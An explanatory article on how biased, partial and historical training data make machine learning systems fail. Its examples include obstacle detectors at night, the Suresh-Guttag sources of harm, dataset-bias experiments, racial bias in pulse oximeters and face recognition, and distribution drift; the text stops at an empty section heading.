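# How biased, partial and historical data cause vulnerabilities, accidents and unintended consequences in machine learning

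## How a learned system depends on its data

In machine learning, programs learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a programmer writes. A hospital that wants to find tumours in scans collects past scans together with the right answers. A training procedure then searches for a formula that reproduces those answers, and the hospital uses the formula on new scans. How well the formula works depends on how closely the collected cases resemble the new ones. They often differ because the collected cases over-represent some circumstances, leave out others, and all come from the past. The resulting failures include weaknesses that an attacker can exploit, accidents, and harmful effects of systems that work just as their makers trained them to.

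Prediction from records is much older than computers. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) begins with the astronomer Edmund Halley, who in 1693 used the birth and death records of the city of Breslau to estimate how many people of each age were alive there. His table has 445 people aged 40 and 436 aged 41, so the chance of dying within the year at 40 is about 2%. Halley needed no theory of why people die to work out a fair price for a life annuity from such figures. The English king was then charging the young too little for annuities and the old too much. But a price based on Breslau's records suits English buyers only if they die at roughly the same rates, and Halley could not check this from the table alone.

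### Training and testing

A detector that decides whether a camera image contains an obstacle learns from training data, in this case images labeled 1 if there is an obstacle and 0 if there is none. The detector is a function with adjustable parameters that turns the pixel values of an image into a number. The Perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957, used a very simple function. As Hardt and Recht describe it, 400 photosensors read an image of 20 by 20 pixels, and the machine computed a weighted sum of the readings. A positive sum meant one class, and any other sum meant the other. Whenever the machine misclassified an image, it adjusted the weights a little. Today's neural networks have many layers and far more parameters, but they still learn by correcting errors on examples.

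Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, an overview for particle physicists, set out the modern procedure. A loss function $L(y, f(x))$ puts a number on how wrong the output $f(x)$ is for an input $x$ whose label is $y$. One common choice is the squared loss, $(y - f(x))^2$. If an image does contain an obstacle and the detector's output is 0.9, the loss is 0.01; if the output is 0.2, the loss is 0.64. Training means lowering the average loss over all $n$ training examples:

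$$R_{\text{emp}}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(y_i, f(x_i))$$

The usual method is gradient descent. The computer calculates how the average would change if each parameter moved slightly, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. The designers then pick a threshold, say 0.5, above which an output counts as "obstacle".

Only the examples enter that average, so a condition's influence on the final parameters grows with its share of the examples and is zero if the condition never occurs among them.

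A flexible model can also reach a low training loss by fitting accidental details of its examples, which is called overfitting. To detect it, designers set aside part of the data before training and measure the model's error on that part. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls this split the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. It works only if the held-out examples play no part in choosing the model, and Duarte and colleagues recommend keeping another portion of the data, the validation set, for such choices.

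It helps to be exact about what a held-out test measures. Write $P$ for the training distribution, meaning how often each kind of input, with its correct answer, occurs in the setting from which the collection came. Write $Q$ for the distribution in deployment, that is, when the trained system is at work in the world on inputs that nobody chose for its training or testing. Each has its own expected loss:

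$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}[L(y,f(x))], \qquad R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}[L(y,f(x))]$$

Since the held-out examples come from the same collection as the training data, their average loss estimates $R_P$. It estimates $R_Q$ only if $P$ and $Q$ are the same. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the relation as

$$R_Q(f) = R_P(f) + \Delta_{P\to Q}(f)$$

where $\Delta$ is the price of changing distributions. This is bookkeeping, not a discovery ($\Delta$ is simply whatever the difference turns out to be), but it makes plain that a larger held-out test pins down $R_P$ more tightly and leaves $\Delta$ as unknown as before. A difference between $P$ and $Q$ is a distribution shift. Tan, Taeihagh and Baxter (2022), in *The Risks of Machine Learning Systems*, point out that held-out accuracy takes for granted that no such shift exists, and that real deployments often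 violate the assumption.

### The same detector by day and by night

Suppose the obstacle detector errs on 2% of day images and on 30% of night images, and that 95% of the held-out images show daytime. (The figures are invented.) Its test error is

$$0.95 \times 2\% + 0.05 \times 30\% = 3.4\%$$

Now put the detector on a vehicle that drives half its hours in the dark:

$$0.50 \times 2\% + 0.50 \times 30\% = 16\%$$

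The error is nearly five times as high because the mix of images is different, although the parameters are the same. Here $\Delta$ is 12.6 percentage points.

The designers could have noticed the problem by splitting the test errors by time of day. Of the 1,000 test images, 950 are from the day and 50 are from the night. The detector makes 19 errors on the day images (2%) and 15 on the night images (30%). Because most of the images are from the day, the overall error rate is only 3.4%, which hides the high error rate at night. The test set also has too few night images to measure that rate well. With only 50, the 95% margin around 30% is about 13 percentage points either way.

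The mix also affects training. Under the 95-to-5 mix, cutting the day error by one percentage point lowers the average error by 0.95 points, while cutting the night error by one point lowers it by 0.05. If the two compete, a change that cuts the day error by one point lowers the average as long as the night error rises by less than 19 points. Under the half-and-half mix, the night error would have to rise by less than one point. Cen and Raghavan (2022) point out in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* that training objectives and performance scores are usually averages, and that a good average guarantees nothing about a particular case. Day and night accuracy need not always compete, because a model with enough capacity may handle both well. Cen and Raghavan accordingly list low capacity as a separate cause of failure, alongside gaps in the data.

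Real detectors do perform much worse after dark, although it is harder to say how much of the loss comes from the training data. In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime driving images and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. At night, mean average precision, a score that rises with the objects found and falls with false alarms, dropped by up to 62.90% relative to clear days. The losses were smaller when averaged over all four conditions, with the least robust detector keeping 69% of its clear-weather score. Mahin and colleagues attribute the losses solely to the change in environment, but their design cannot support that conclusion. The clear images came from one collection and the bad-weather images from another, which had no clear-day images for comparison, so cameras, places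 and labelling habits may have differed as well as the light.

*Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (George, Khalid and colleagues, 2026) makes a tighter comparison by staying within a single collection of European street scenes. It varies the training images and measures how many pedestrians a detector misses at night. The Pedestron detector missed 20% after training on day images and 14% after training on real night images. For the YOLO detector, the figures were 19% and 16%. Night images helped, but most of the misses remained. A larger set of night images might have removed some more, but a dark figure on a dark street is hard to see whatever the training data contain.

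### Skewed, partial and historical data

The data in the day and night example are skewed because they include every relevant condition but in the wrong proportions. Partial data omit some cases, groups, places or conditions entirely, as when the collection has no snow. Historical data predate deployment and reflect the conditions and human decisions of that earlier time. Most real collections have all three properties, but distinguishing them is useful because they call for different remedies.

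Skew is the mildest of these problems, at least when the designers know the proportions in deployment. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a standard correction called importance weighting, which counts each example in proportion to how much more common its kind is in deployment than in the data. In the example, a night image gets a weight of 0.50/0.05 = 10 and a day image gets 0.50/0.95, or about 0.53. The 19 day errors then count as 10 and the 15 night errors as 150, for a total of 160 in 1,000, or the correct 16%. Designers can also use the same weights in the training average. However, the weighted results are noisy because they depend mostly on a small number of night images, and the noise grows without limit as those images become rarer.

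Weighting fails completely when there are no such examples to weight. Zhao gives a short proof that no other method can replace it without further assumptions. Let $A$ be a set of inputs that never occurs under $P$ but does occur under $Q$, such as scenes with snow. Two worlds could have the same correct answers for every input outside $A$ and opposite answers for every input inside it. The training data would be identical in both worlds, so a learner that has only those data must produce the same model in both, and on each input in $A$ that model is wrong in at least one of them. In practice, designers assume that snowy scenes resemble snowless ones in some ways, and they are often right, but they cannot check this assumption with a held-out test that contains no snow.

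Historical data causes problems because $P$ stays fixed when collection stops, while $Q$ keeps changing. A detector trained on images that predate electric scooters has a gap that did not exist when its designers collected the images. Sometimes the correct answer changes, as when a new law gives an old road marking a different meaning. Importance weighting then fails for another reason, since it requires that the same input keep the same correct answer. Amodei and colleagues call that requirement very strong and untestable, and worry that it could lead to silent failures. More data from the same years would improve coverage of those years but not of later changes.

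Here, "retrospective partiality" means that data record the past, and only part of it. The phrase is sometimes used this way, but it has no settled technical definition. Halley's table is a good example, since it held what the parishes of one town had recorded about past births and deaths.

### Vulnerabilities, accidents and unintended consequences

The same flaw in the data can do harm in several ways, and the terms for these need care because authors define them differently.

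A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit on purpose. The *vulnerability* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's computer security glossary is a little broader, and also covers weaknesses that a threat source could trigger. Suppose a warehouse relies on a patrol robot whose detector often misses people in dark clothing at night, because few such people appeared in its training images. A thief who learns this could wear dark clothing to avoid detection. The weakness is a vulnerability even if no thief ever exploits it.

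An accident is harm from a failure that nobody intended and no attacker caused. For example, the same robot, with the same detector, might run into a night-shift worker in a navy coat.

An unintended consequence is an effect that nobody sought from a system doing what its designers trained it to do. For example, a city might train a model on old telephone complaints about broken street lamps to predict where the next complaints will come from. If the predictions are accurate and the city uses them to send out repair crews, streets whose residents seldom call will stay dark. Better accuracy would not help, because complaints are only a partial record of broken lamps.

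In 2016, Amodei and colleagues defined accidents as "unintended and harmful behavior" that can result from the poor design of AI systems in real use. Their definition is broader than the one above because it includes systems that perfectly pursue a badly chosen objective, so the street-lamp model's behaviour could well count as an accident. They sorted accidents by the source of the design problem: the objective itself, the resources needed to check the system's behaviour against it, or the learning process. Problems caused by "insufficient or poorly curated training data" belong to the last group. Their running example was a cleaning robot that had found harsh materials useful on factory floors and could do a lot of harm with them in an office. They wanted a system in this situation to perform well often on the new distribution and to recognise when it does not.

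*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) catalogues both attacks and mishaps for engineers, lawyers and policymakers. It lists eleven intentional failures, in which an adversary tries to subvert the system, and six unintentional ones. The unintentional failures include distributional shift and incomplete testing, meaning that nobody tried the system in the realistic conditions it would face. As an example of distributional shift, the paper cites an experiment in which researchers trained two software agents to reach a goal in a simulated world without touching lava. The agents succeeded in training, but they no longer avoided the lava when the researchers moved it slightly.

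The catalogue defines an unintentional failure as a "formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". This definition fits the street-lamp model better than it fits a detector that misses a pedestrian, because the detector's output is plainly incorrect. Sorting by intent also separates failures that can have the same cause. The patrol robot's weakness at night would count as an intentional failure if a thief exploited it and an unintentional one if a worker got hurt, even though missing images would be the cause in both cases and the repair would probably be the same.

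A later objection is that both schemes leave out the people and institutions around a system. After reviewing real incidents, Raji and Dobbe (2023) concluded in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* that the existing vocabulary captures a range of problems but needs a wider, socio-technical framing that covers these people and institutions as well as code and data. The invented detector illustrates their point. Its data were 95% daytime, but a person read the 3.4% figure and sent the vehicle out after dark. Keeping the vehicle in the depot at night would have prevented the harm without any new images.

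## What "biased data" means: skewed samples, gaps and faulty measurement

The phrase "biased data", often blamed when a learned system fails, covers problems that need different repairs. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) illustrates this with two invented colleagues. One builds a smile detector and notices that it misses more smiles on women than on men. She collects more images of women until both sexes are equally common, and the detector improves on women. Her co-worker trains a model to predict which job candidates are suitable, using ratings that people gave to earlier candidates. His model seldom recommends women, so he too adds many more women's records, but the model does not improve.

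The smile detector had too few examples, whereas the job data had enough examples but wrong labels, because a rating is only somebody's opinion of a candidate's ability. Suppose that 40% of the men and 40% of the women are qualified, and that the raters approve every qualified man but only half of the qualified women. The raters then approve 40% of men and 20% of women, and a model that reproduces their labels perfectly will do the same. Having the same people rate ten times as many women would only make the estimate of 20% more precise. A held-out test would not reveal the problem, because its labels come from the same raters and the model would get a perfect score.

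Data bias here means a systematic difference between the data and either the inputs the system will receive or what it should learn. The smile images differed from the inputs the detector would receive, and the ratings differed from what the hiring model should learn.

### Seven places where harm can enter

The 2019 paper lists six sources of harm. A later version, Suresh and Guttag (2021), *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, adds learning bias as a seventh and replaces the smile detector example with a model that misses heart attacks in women.

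| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The data describe the world correctly, but the system ought not to reproduce that world | Women ran 5% of Fortune 500 companies in 2018; should an image search for "CEO" show 5% women? |
| Representation bias | The sample has too few examples of some part of the population | About 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a widely used image collection, come from the United States and 1% from China |
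| Measurement bias | A recorded quantity is a poor substitute for the one that matters, or a poorer one for some groups | Arrests stand in for crimes, although police watch some communities more closely |
| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups in which the same input means different things | A general language tool mistakes a local rapper's lyrics for aggression |
| Learning bias | The training method widens differences in performance | A compact model keeps the most frequent features and loses rare ones |
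| Evaluation bias | The test data or the score conceal a failure | Dark-skinned women appear in 4.4% of the images in one face benchmark |
| Deployment bias | People use the output for something other than its intended purpose | Courts use a prediction of reoffending to help set the length of a sentence |

Only the first three are faults in the training data. Aggregation and learning bias come from the choice of model and training method, and the last two come from testing and use. The categories also overlap. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) traces all seven in a single technology, which recognizes people by their voices.

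Historical bias can be present in newly collected data, because the term does not refer to the data's age. Suresh and Guttag classify thirty-year-old data from Boston as an example of representation bias instead, since today's Boston has a different population. To diagnose historical bias, someone has to decide what the system ought to produce, and no statistic computed from the data can settle that.

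The notation in the 2021 version explains why the two colleagues got different results. A sampling function $s$ picks people from the population, and two further functions, $r$ and $t$, turn what the designers care about into recorded inputs and labels. Collecting more data or reweighting existing data changes $s$ but not $r$ or $t$. That was enough for the smile detector, but the hiring model needed a different $t$, meaning a better way of judging candidates. Suresh and Guttag warn that anyone who repairs a dataset by changing the sample is assuming, usually without stating it, that the measurements are acceptable.

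### Skewed samples, and small groups in fair ones

Many influential datasets are skewed towards whoever or whatever was easy to record. The textbook chapter *Datasets* describes TIMIT, a collection of American speech from the late 1980s that became a standard test for speech recognition. Of its 630 speakers, most worked for Texas Instruments, 70 per cent were men, 578 were white, 26 were Black and two were American Indian. A dataset's categories can be skewed too. The best-known version of ImageNet sorts pictures into 1,000 classes, of which 118 are breeds of dog and three are kinds of person (groom, baseball player and scuba diver).

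The same chapter describes how researchers built MNIST, a famous collection of handwritten digits, from an older one whose training digits came from Census Bureau employees and whose test digits came from high school students. They mixed the two groups' digits and split them again, so that both groups appeared in the training and test sets. This made the benchmark cleaner but hid the skew, and the test no longer measured how well a model trained on civil servants' handwriting can read teenagers' handwriting.

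A sample with the right proportions can still underserve small groups. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical dataset of adults aged 18 to 40, about 5% of whom are pregnant. Even if the sample matches the population perfectly and the system later serves the same population, it will probably be less reliable for pregnant patients.

One reason is that there are too few examples, as with the obstacle detector's 50 night images. A random sample of 1,000 adults has only about 50 pregnant people, but a sample of a million has about 50,000. A bigger sample with the same proportions therefore helps, because the count matters more than the share for this problem.

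A bigger sample does not help if the model is too simple to treat the groups differently. Take an invented blood test whose values spread evenly from 0 to 20. In most people a value above 10 means disease, but in a 5% minority the line is at 6. The designers fit a single cut-off, $c$, somewhere between the two. The majority's error rate is $(10-c)/20$, the minority's is $(c-6)/20$, and the average is

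$$0.95 \times \frac{10-c}{20} + 0.05 \times \frac{c-6}{20}$$

The average error is lowest at $c = 10$, where it is 1%, with no error for the majority and 20% for the minority. A million more patients in the same proportions would give the same cut-off. Adding only minority patients until the groups were equal in size would not solve the problem either, because every cut-off between 6 and 10 would then give the same 10% average error. The model needs an input that separates the groups, such as which group each patient belongs to. This problem is the aggregation bias listed in the table above.

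Models are not always less accurate for small or disadvantaged groups. The Adult dataset, taken from the 1994 US census, is used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. According to *Datasets*, a standard model is right about 85% of the time overall, 91% of the time for Black people and nearly 93% for women. Almost all of the Black people and women in the data earned less than the threshold, so "less" was nearly always the correct answer. The high accuracy for these groups is therefore very weak evidence that the model can identify the few members who earned more.

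### What it means that a case never turned up

Suppose a condition is missing from the data altogether. For example, designers look through 10,000 driving images and find no overturned lorry. How rare must overturned lorries be?

If they appear in a fraction $p$ of all scenes and the images are independent, the chance that none of $n$ images contains one is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-np}$ when $p$ is small. The largest $p$ that leaves this chance at 5% or more satisfies

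$$e^{-np} = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With $n = 10{,}000$, the upper limit at 95% confidence is 0.0003, or about 1 in 3,300. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the images are consistent with any rate below that limit. A fleet of vehicles that meets a million independent scenes could encounter as many as 300 overturned lorries, even though its training data contained none.

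The same calculation applies to errors. A detector that makes no mistakes on 50 night images could still have an error rate of about 6% at night. The calculation also shows that designers need about 30,000 scenes for a 95% chance of capturing at least one example of something that occurs once in 10,000 scenes. One example is hardly enough to learn from, and a hundred would take about a million scenes.

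All of this assumes that the images are independent, which is rarely true of real collections. Suppose the 10,000 images are frames from 100 drives and the missing condition is snow. Because snow tends to last for a whole drive, the relevant $n$ is closer to 100, and the limit rises to 3%. The rule also applies only to the setting the images came from, so 10,000 images from Arizona can't be used to put a limit on how common snow is in Norway.

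A large dataset can amount to very few independent cases. In *Classification, Slippage, Failure and Discovery*, Böhlen (2021) trained a classifier on photographs of groceries from one shop in western New York and tested it on two others. Overall accuracy was about 90%, but it was much lower for canned goods and drinks. Shops differed in how they arranged these products and in the sizes they stocked. One with less affluent customers sold more large cans, while another catered to people who could afford small ones. Although he had several thousand photographs, his training data included only one example of how a shop stocks its shelves. Someone listing the conditions the data should cover would probably not have thought of can size.

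### The bias that every learner needs

An old objection to calls for removing bias is that a learner without any bias cannot learn. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued this in 1980 in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. He used "bias" to mean whatever makes a learner prefer one rule over another when both fit the training examples equally well.

A small example shows his point. Four yes-or-no features can describe 16 different objects. If a learner sees the correct answers for 10 of them, $2^6 = 64$ rules fit those answers and differ on the other six objects. For any one of those six, 32 of the rules give yes and 32 give no, so a learner with no preference among the rules can only guess. A learner that prefers simple rules, such as those that depend on a single feature, can make a prediction, which will be right if the correct answers do follow such a rule.

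Mitchell was right, but his argument does not justify using skewed or mislabelled data. He was describing a property of the learner, which researchers now usually call inductive bias, whereas data bias is a property of the examples. The two interact because inductive bias determines what a model does in the gaps in its data. Many image models have a built-in assumption that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in the picture, so they can recognise a pedestrian at the left edge after training only on pedestrians in the middle. A preference for frequent features, however, makes the effects of a shortage of rare examples worse.

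### Can anyone measure the bias of a dataset?

If data bias is a difference between the data and the world, measuring it requires a faithful record of the world. Torralba and Efros (2011) point out in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* that such a record would itself be a dataset and might be biased too, so they compared datasets with one another. In a game they called "Name That Dataset", they trained a classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 collections to tell which collection a picture came from. If all 12 were fair samples of the same visual world, the classifier could only guess and would be right 8% of the time. It was right 39% of the time.

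Some of that was expected, since one collection leaned towards city scenes and another towards the countryside. But the effect remained when the test used only cropped images of cars from five of the collections. The classifier identified the source of 61% of the cars, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 tended to show cars from the side, and ImageNet had a lot of racing cars.

Torralba and Efros also measured how much such differences reduce a classifier's performance. They trained car classifiers on each of six collections and tested them on all six. On average, the classifiers scored 53.4% on the collection they were trained on and 27.5% on the others. The drop ranged from 7% for a collection called PASCAL to 73% for Caltech-101. These drops reflect differences in difficulty between the collections as well as bias. A classifier trained on ImageNet to find people scored 20.7% there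 and 33.9% on the other collections, which suggests that ImageNet was a harder test.

Researchers spent the next decade building far larger and more varied collections. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the game with three of them: YFCC, which comes from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and CC and DataComp, which come from the wider web. A modern neural network, trained on a million images from each collection, named the right source for 84.7% of new images, where guessing would give 33.3%. Twenty researchers who tried the same task, with unlimited time to browse labelled examples, averaged 45.4%.

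When Liu and He drew three sets at random from YFCC alone, accuracy on new images fell to no better than guessing, so the network had not just memorised its training images. They also blurred the images, added noise or shrank them to test whether technical traces such as file compression revealed which dataset an image came from. Accuracy stayed at 68% or more, and they concluded that the network was using more than these traces.

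Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, disagree. They became suspicious because a tiny network with 7,000 parameters had scored 72.4% in the 2024 results, far above the human researchers. They noticed that the original images differ in size across the three collections. Resizing every image to the same dimensions, as is usual before training, leaves faint traces of the original size, which blurring the images or adding noise may not remove.

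In one test, they made 1,000 meaningless computer-generated textures at 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, and gave them to three networks trained to name the dataset an image came from. Each network assigned between 746 and 831 of them to DataComp. When the textures were 640 by 640 pixels, a size typical of CC, the networks assigned about half to CC. Shrinking real images further before enlarging them again, which disturbs the traces, cut accuracy from around 85% to around 70%. Image size therefore matters a good deal, although 70% is still about twice the rate for guessing.

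Saleknia and Sabokrou also argue that the collections hardly differ in content. They took descriptions of the images from DINOv2, a network that learned to represent pictures without labels, and had a program sort these descriptions into three clusters by similarity. Even with the most favourable pairing of clusters and datasets, only 46.95% of images were in the cluster paired with their dataset. They call this near chance, which seems an overstatement, since it is almost 14 points above the 33.3% expected from guessing. The result also depends on the method, as a simple classifier trained with the dataset labels got 66.9% from the same kind of descriptions. Some of that accuracy probably reflects image size, because such a classifier could also tell DataComp images from artificially sharpened copies with the same content 76.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

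An earlier experiment gives better evidence on content because it discarded the pixels. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (Zeng, Yin and Liu, 2024) used a model to write a one-sentence caption for each image, then trained a classifier to name the dataset from the caption alone. The classifier was right 63.8% of the time. Accuracy was 69.8% with maps that showed only what kind of object each part of the image contained. Image size might influence a caption slightly, but it is unlikely to explain a 30-point advantage over guessing. YFCC has more outdoor scenes and DataComp more digital graphics. The 84.7% figure probably exaggerates how much the collections differ in content, and "near chance" probably understates it.

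Whoever is right about image size, the game measures something narrower than bias. For two datasets of equal size, the best possible classifier has an accuracy of

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \text{TV}\right), \qquad \text{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |P(k) - Q(k)|$$

where $P(k)$ and $Q(k)$ are the shares of images of kind $k$ in each. TV, the total variation distance, is 0 for identical datasets and 1 for datasets with nothing in common. Compare a collection that is 95% day and 5% night with one that is half and half. TV is 0.45, so a classifier that sees only whether it is day or night can name the dataset 72.5% of the time. But a difference in file size that has no effect on any useful task could push the figure to 100%. And two collections that both lack snow may be impossible to tell apart. The random sets that Liu and He drew from YFCC had no bias relative to one another, yet each one had every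 bias of YFCC.

A designer who knows the task can do better by measuring errors under specified conditions against a trusted reference. Researchers have done this for pulse oximeters and face recognition.

### Pulse oximeters on darker skin

A pulse oximeter is a clip, usually worn on a finger, that estimates the percentage of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen. It shines red and infrared light through the finger, and haemoglobin absorbs the two differently depending on whether it holds oxygen. The device converts the light readings into the estimate. Manufacturers fit this conversion to measurements on volunteers, so it depends on its data much as a trained model does. Skin pigment probably changes how the light that gets through relates to the oxygen level.

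Researchers can check a pulse oximeter against a sample of arterial blood. In 2020 the physician Michael Sjoding and colleagues did this with hospital records, looking for hidden low oxygen, meaning a true level below 88% when the oximeter showed a reassuring 92 to 96%. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for clinicians, reports that they found it in 11.7% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients. According to *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry*, a laboratory study of one maker's devices, researchers first reported in 2005 that some oximeters read too high on healthy volunteers with dark skin.

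Most later studies also found a racial gap, but a smaller one. *A review of the effect of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy* lists a study of 26,603 intensive-care patients in which the rate of hidden low oxygen was 6.2% for Black patients and 3.6% for white patients. In *Association of Race With Pulse Oximetry Accuracy in Hospitalized Children*, the rates were 9.6% for Black children and 5.8% for white children. *Racial bias and reproducibility in pulse oximetry among medical and surgical inpatients* found more hidden low oxygen among Black than white veterans on general wards, though it also mentions a study of 19 Black adults that found no significant difference by race.

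Measurements with a small average error can still be dangerously wrong for individual patients. In another study listed in the review, covering about 151,000 paired readings, the average error was +0.6 percentage points for Black patients and −0.2 for white patients, a gap of less than one point. But the errors varied more for Black patients, with a standard deviation of 9.1 points against 6.3 for white patients. Subtracting a constant from Black patients' readings would remove the gap in the averages but not the extra variation, which also produces dangerous misreadings.

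This evidence has weaknesses. *Racial effects on Masimo pulse oximetry* argues that nearly all the recent hospital studies, including Sjoding's, pool devices from several makers, so their results may not hold for any one maker's devices. The large studies in the review also rely on patients' self-reported race, a rough substitute for skin colour. *Racial and Ethnic Disparities in Occult Hypoxemia Prevalence and Clinical Outcomes*, a systematic review, concludes that hidden low oxygen is likely more common in Black patients, but that the evidence on differences in outcomes is insufficient for firm conclusions, though it finds suggestive signs of poorer treatment.

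A machine learning system that takes oximeter readings as input inherits the error. Suppose that a hospital trains a model to estimate the risk of low oxygen from the reading alone, that 90% of its patients are white and 10% are Black, and that Sjoding's rates apply. For readings of 92 to 96% the model will learn a risk of

$$0.9 \times 3.6\% + 0.1 \times 11.7\% \approx 4.4\%$$

which is somewhat too high for white patients and less than 40% of the true figure for Black patients. If the labels also come from the oximeter, the outcome is worse, since the model never learns that these patients were short of oxygen and the held-out test never counts them as errors. More readings from the same devices would not help.

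Testing guidance for oximeters shows how little evidence a safety check can rest on. In 2013 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended testing an oximeter on at least 10 healthy volunteers, including at least two people with dark skin, or 15% of the group if that was more. The approximation $3/n$ doesn't work for a sample of two, but the exact formula, $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, does. If a device works well on both people, it could still work badly on up to 78% of dark-skinned people, at 95% confidence. Taking many readings from each person does little to lower that figure, because readings from the same person are not independent. In January 2025 the FDA published a draft that proposed testing on 150 or more people and grading their skin tone on a standard scale.

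Consumer wearables that estimate oxygen saturation may face lighter regulation. Under FDA guidance of January 2026, they can count as wellness products, which the agency does not examine as medical devices, according to Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*. The displayed values must have been validated, but it is unclear what validation the agency expects. Manufacturers are also working on the sensors. Medtronic has FDA clearance for a processor designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones, although clearance does not show how much the processor reduces the differences.

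### Face recognition

Face analysis became the best-known example of data bias through *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They assembled 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and ran them through three commercial programs that classify faces as male or female. The programs misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

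Earlier tests had missed this because they included few dark-skinned women. According to Suresh and Guttag, dark-skinned women made up 7.4% of the images in one common benchmark, Adience, and 4.4% in another, IJB-A. If a program gets 34.7% of a 4.4% group wrong, those mistakes add only 1.5 percentage points to its overall error rate. They classify the case as evaluation bias, which is sensible because the audit showed directly that the benchmarks were inadequate. The audit did not examine the companies' training data. A shortage of dark-skinned women there is a likely cause of the errors, but a camera that exposes dark skin poorly could also contribute.

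Classifying a face as male or female is also a different task from recognising whose face it is. The main evidence on recognition is a December 2019 report by NIST, the US standards institute, which tested 189 algorithms on more than 18 million images. When deciding whether two photographs showed the same person, many algorithms wrongly matched different people 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. The size of this gap varied widely between algorithms, and some of the most accurate ones showed little difference.

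In the NIST results, algorithms from American developers had high rates of false matches for East Asian faces, but some developed in China did not. If the faces or the cameras were the cause, both groups of algorithms should have had high rates. The contrast suggests that the training data matter, since Chinese developers presumably had more East Asian faces to train on. NIST did not have the training data and could not confirm this. The figures describe algorithms from 2019, not those in use today.

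The harm from an error in face-analysis software depends on how the software is used. Böhlen recalls a man of Asian descent whose passport application failed because software judged that his eyes were closed in the photograph. He could point to his open eyes, but an error is harder to dispute in a police search, which compares one image with a large database. Suppose the database has a million faces and the software wrongly matches one pair of strangers in a million. A search will then produce one false match on average. For a group with ten times that rate, a search of a million faces from the same group will produce an average of ten.

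In January 2020 police in Detroit wrongly arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for stealing watches from a shop. Face recognition software had matched a blurry still from the shop's surveillance video to an old driving-licence photograph of him. Detectives put that photograph in a line-up and showed the line-up to a security contractor, who had seen the video but not the theft, and she picked him out. He spent about 30 hours in custody. By January 2025 *The Washington Post* had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States that followed a face recognition match, most of them of Black people.

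The public record does not show whether more varied training data would have prevented any one of these arrests, since a poor image can produce a false match for anybody. In Williams's case, the line-up made matters worse. The software had selected his photograph because it resembled the man in the video, and the witness then judged the same resemblance, so she added almost no independent evidence. When Detroit settled his lawsuit in 2024, it agreed that its police would no longer arrest people based solely on a face recognition result or on a line-up that directly follows one.

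## When the world changes after the data are collected

Drift is distribution shift over time. The harm it causes and the available fixes depend on which part of the distribution has changed.

### Three ways a distribution can move

The distribution of inputs $x$ and correct answers $y$ splits into factors in two ways:

$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$$

Here $P(x)$ is how often each input occurs, and $P(y\mid x)$ is how likely each answer is for a given input. In the second version, $P(y)$ is how common each answer is, and $P(x\mid y)$ is how likely each input is for a given answer.

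In covariate shift, $P(x)$ changes and $P(y\mid x)$ stays the same. For example, when a city replaces its orange street lamps with white ones, night images look different, but the same things still count as obstacles. In label shift, $P(y)$ changes and $P(x\mid y)$ stays the same. When a bottling plant buys a gentler conveyor, its inspection camera records fewer cracked bottles, but the cracks look the same. In concept drift, $P(y\mid x)$ changes. As a gas sensor ages, a voltage that once indicated safe air may come to indicate a dangerous concentration.

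*dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026), which describes software for detecting such shifts, gives medical examples of the three kinds: a new laboratory testing protocol, a seasonal rise in a disease, and a treatment that alters the course of an illness. It warns of "silent failures", in which a system keeps producing predictions with no sign that anything is wrong. Real changes often mix the three kinds, and label shift normally alters $P(y\mid x)$ as well.

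Covariate shift can do damage even though the right answers have not changed. Lecture notes on data mining from Carnegie Mellon University explain that most models are only local approximations, and the best approximation depends on where the data lie. Suppose a car's braking distance in metres is $v^2/200$, where $v$ is its speed in km/h, and a designer fits a straight line to data spread evenly between 0 and 50 km/h. Within that range, the line is off by at most about 2 metres, but at 100 km/h it predicts 23 metres when the car needs 50.

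The lecture notes' main example of concept drift is Google Flu Trends, which estimated the amount of influenza from people's Google searches. It worked at first. According to a commentary by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, it was overpredicting flu by a factor of two by 2013, and Google shut it down in 2015. The same searches no longer corresponded to the same amount of flu. Google released few details, but changes to its own search product seem to have been part of the cause.

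### When the condition becomes rarer

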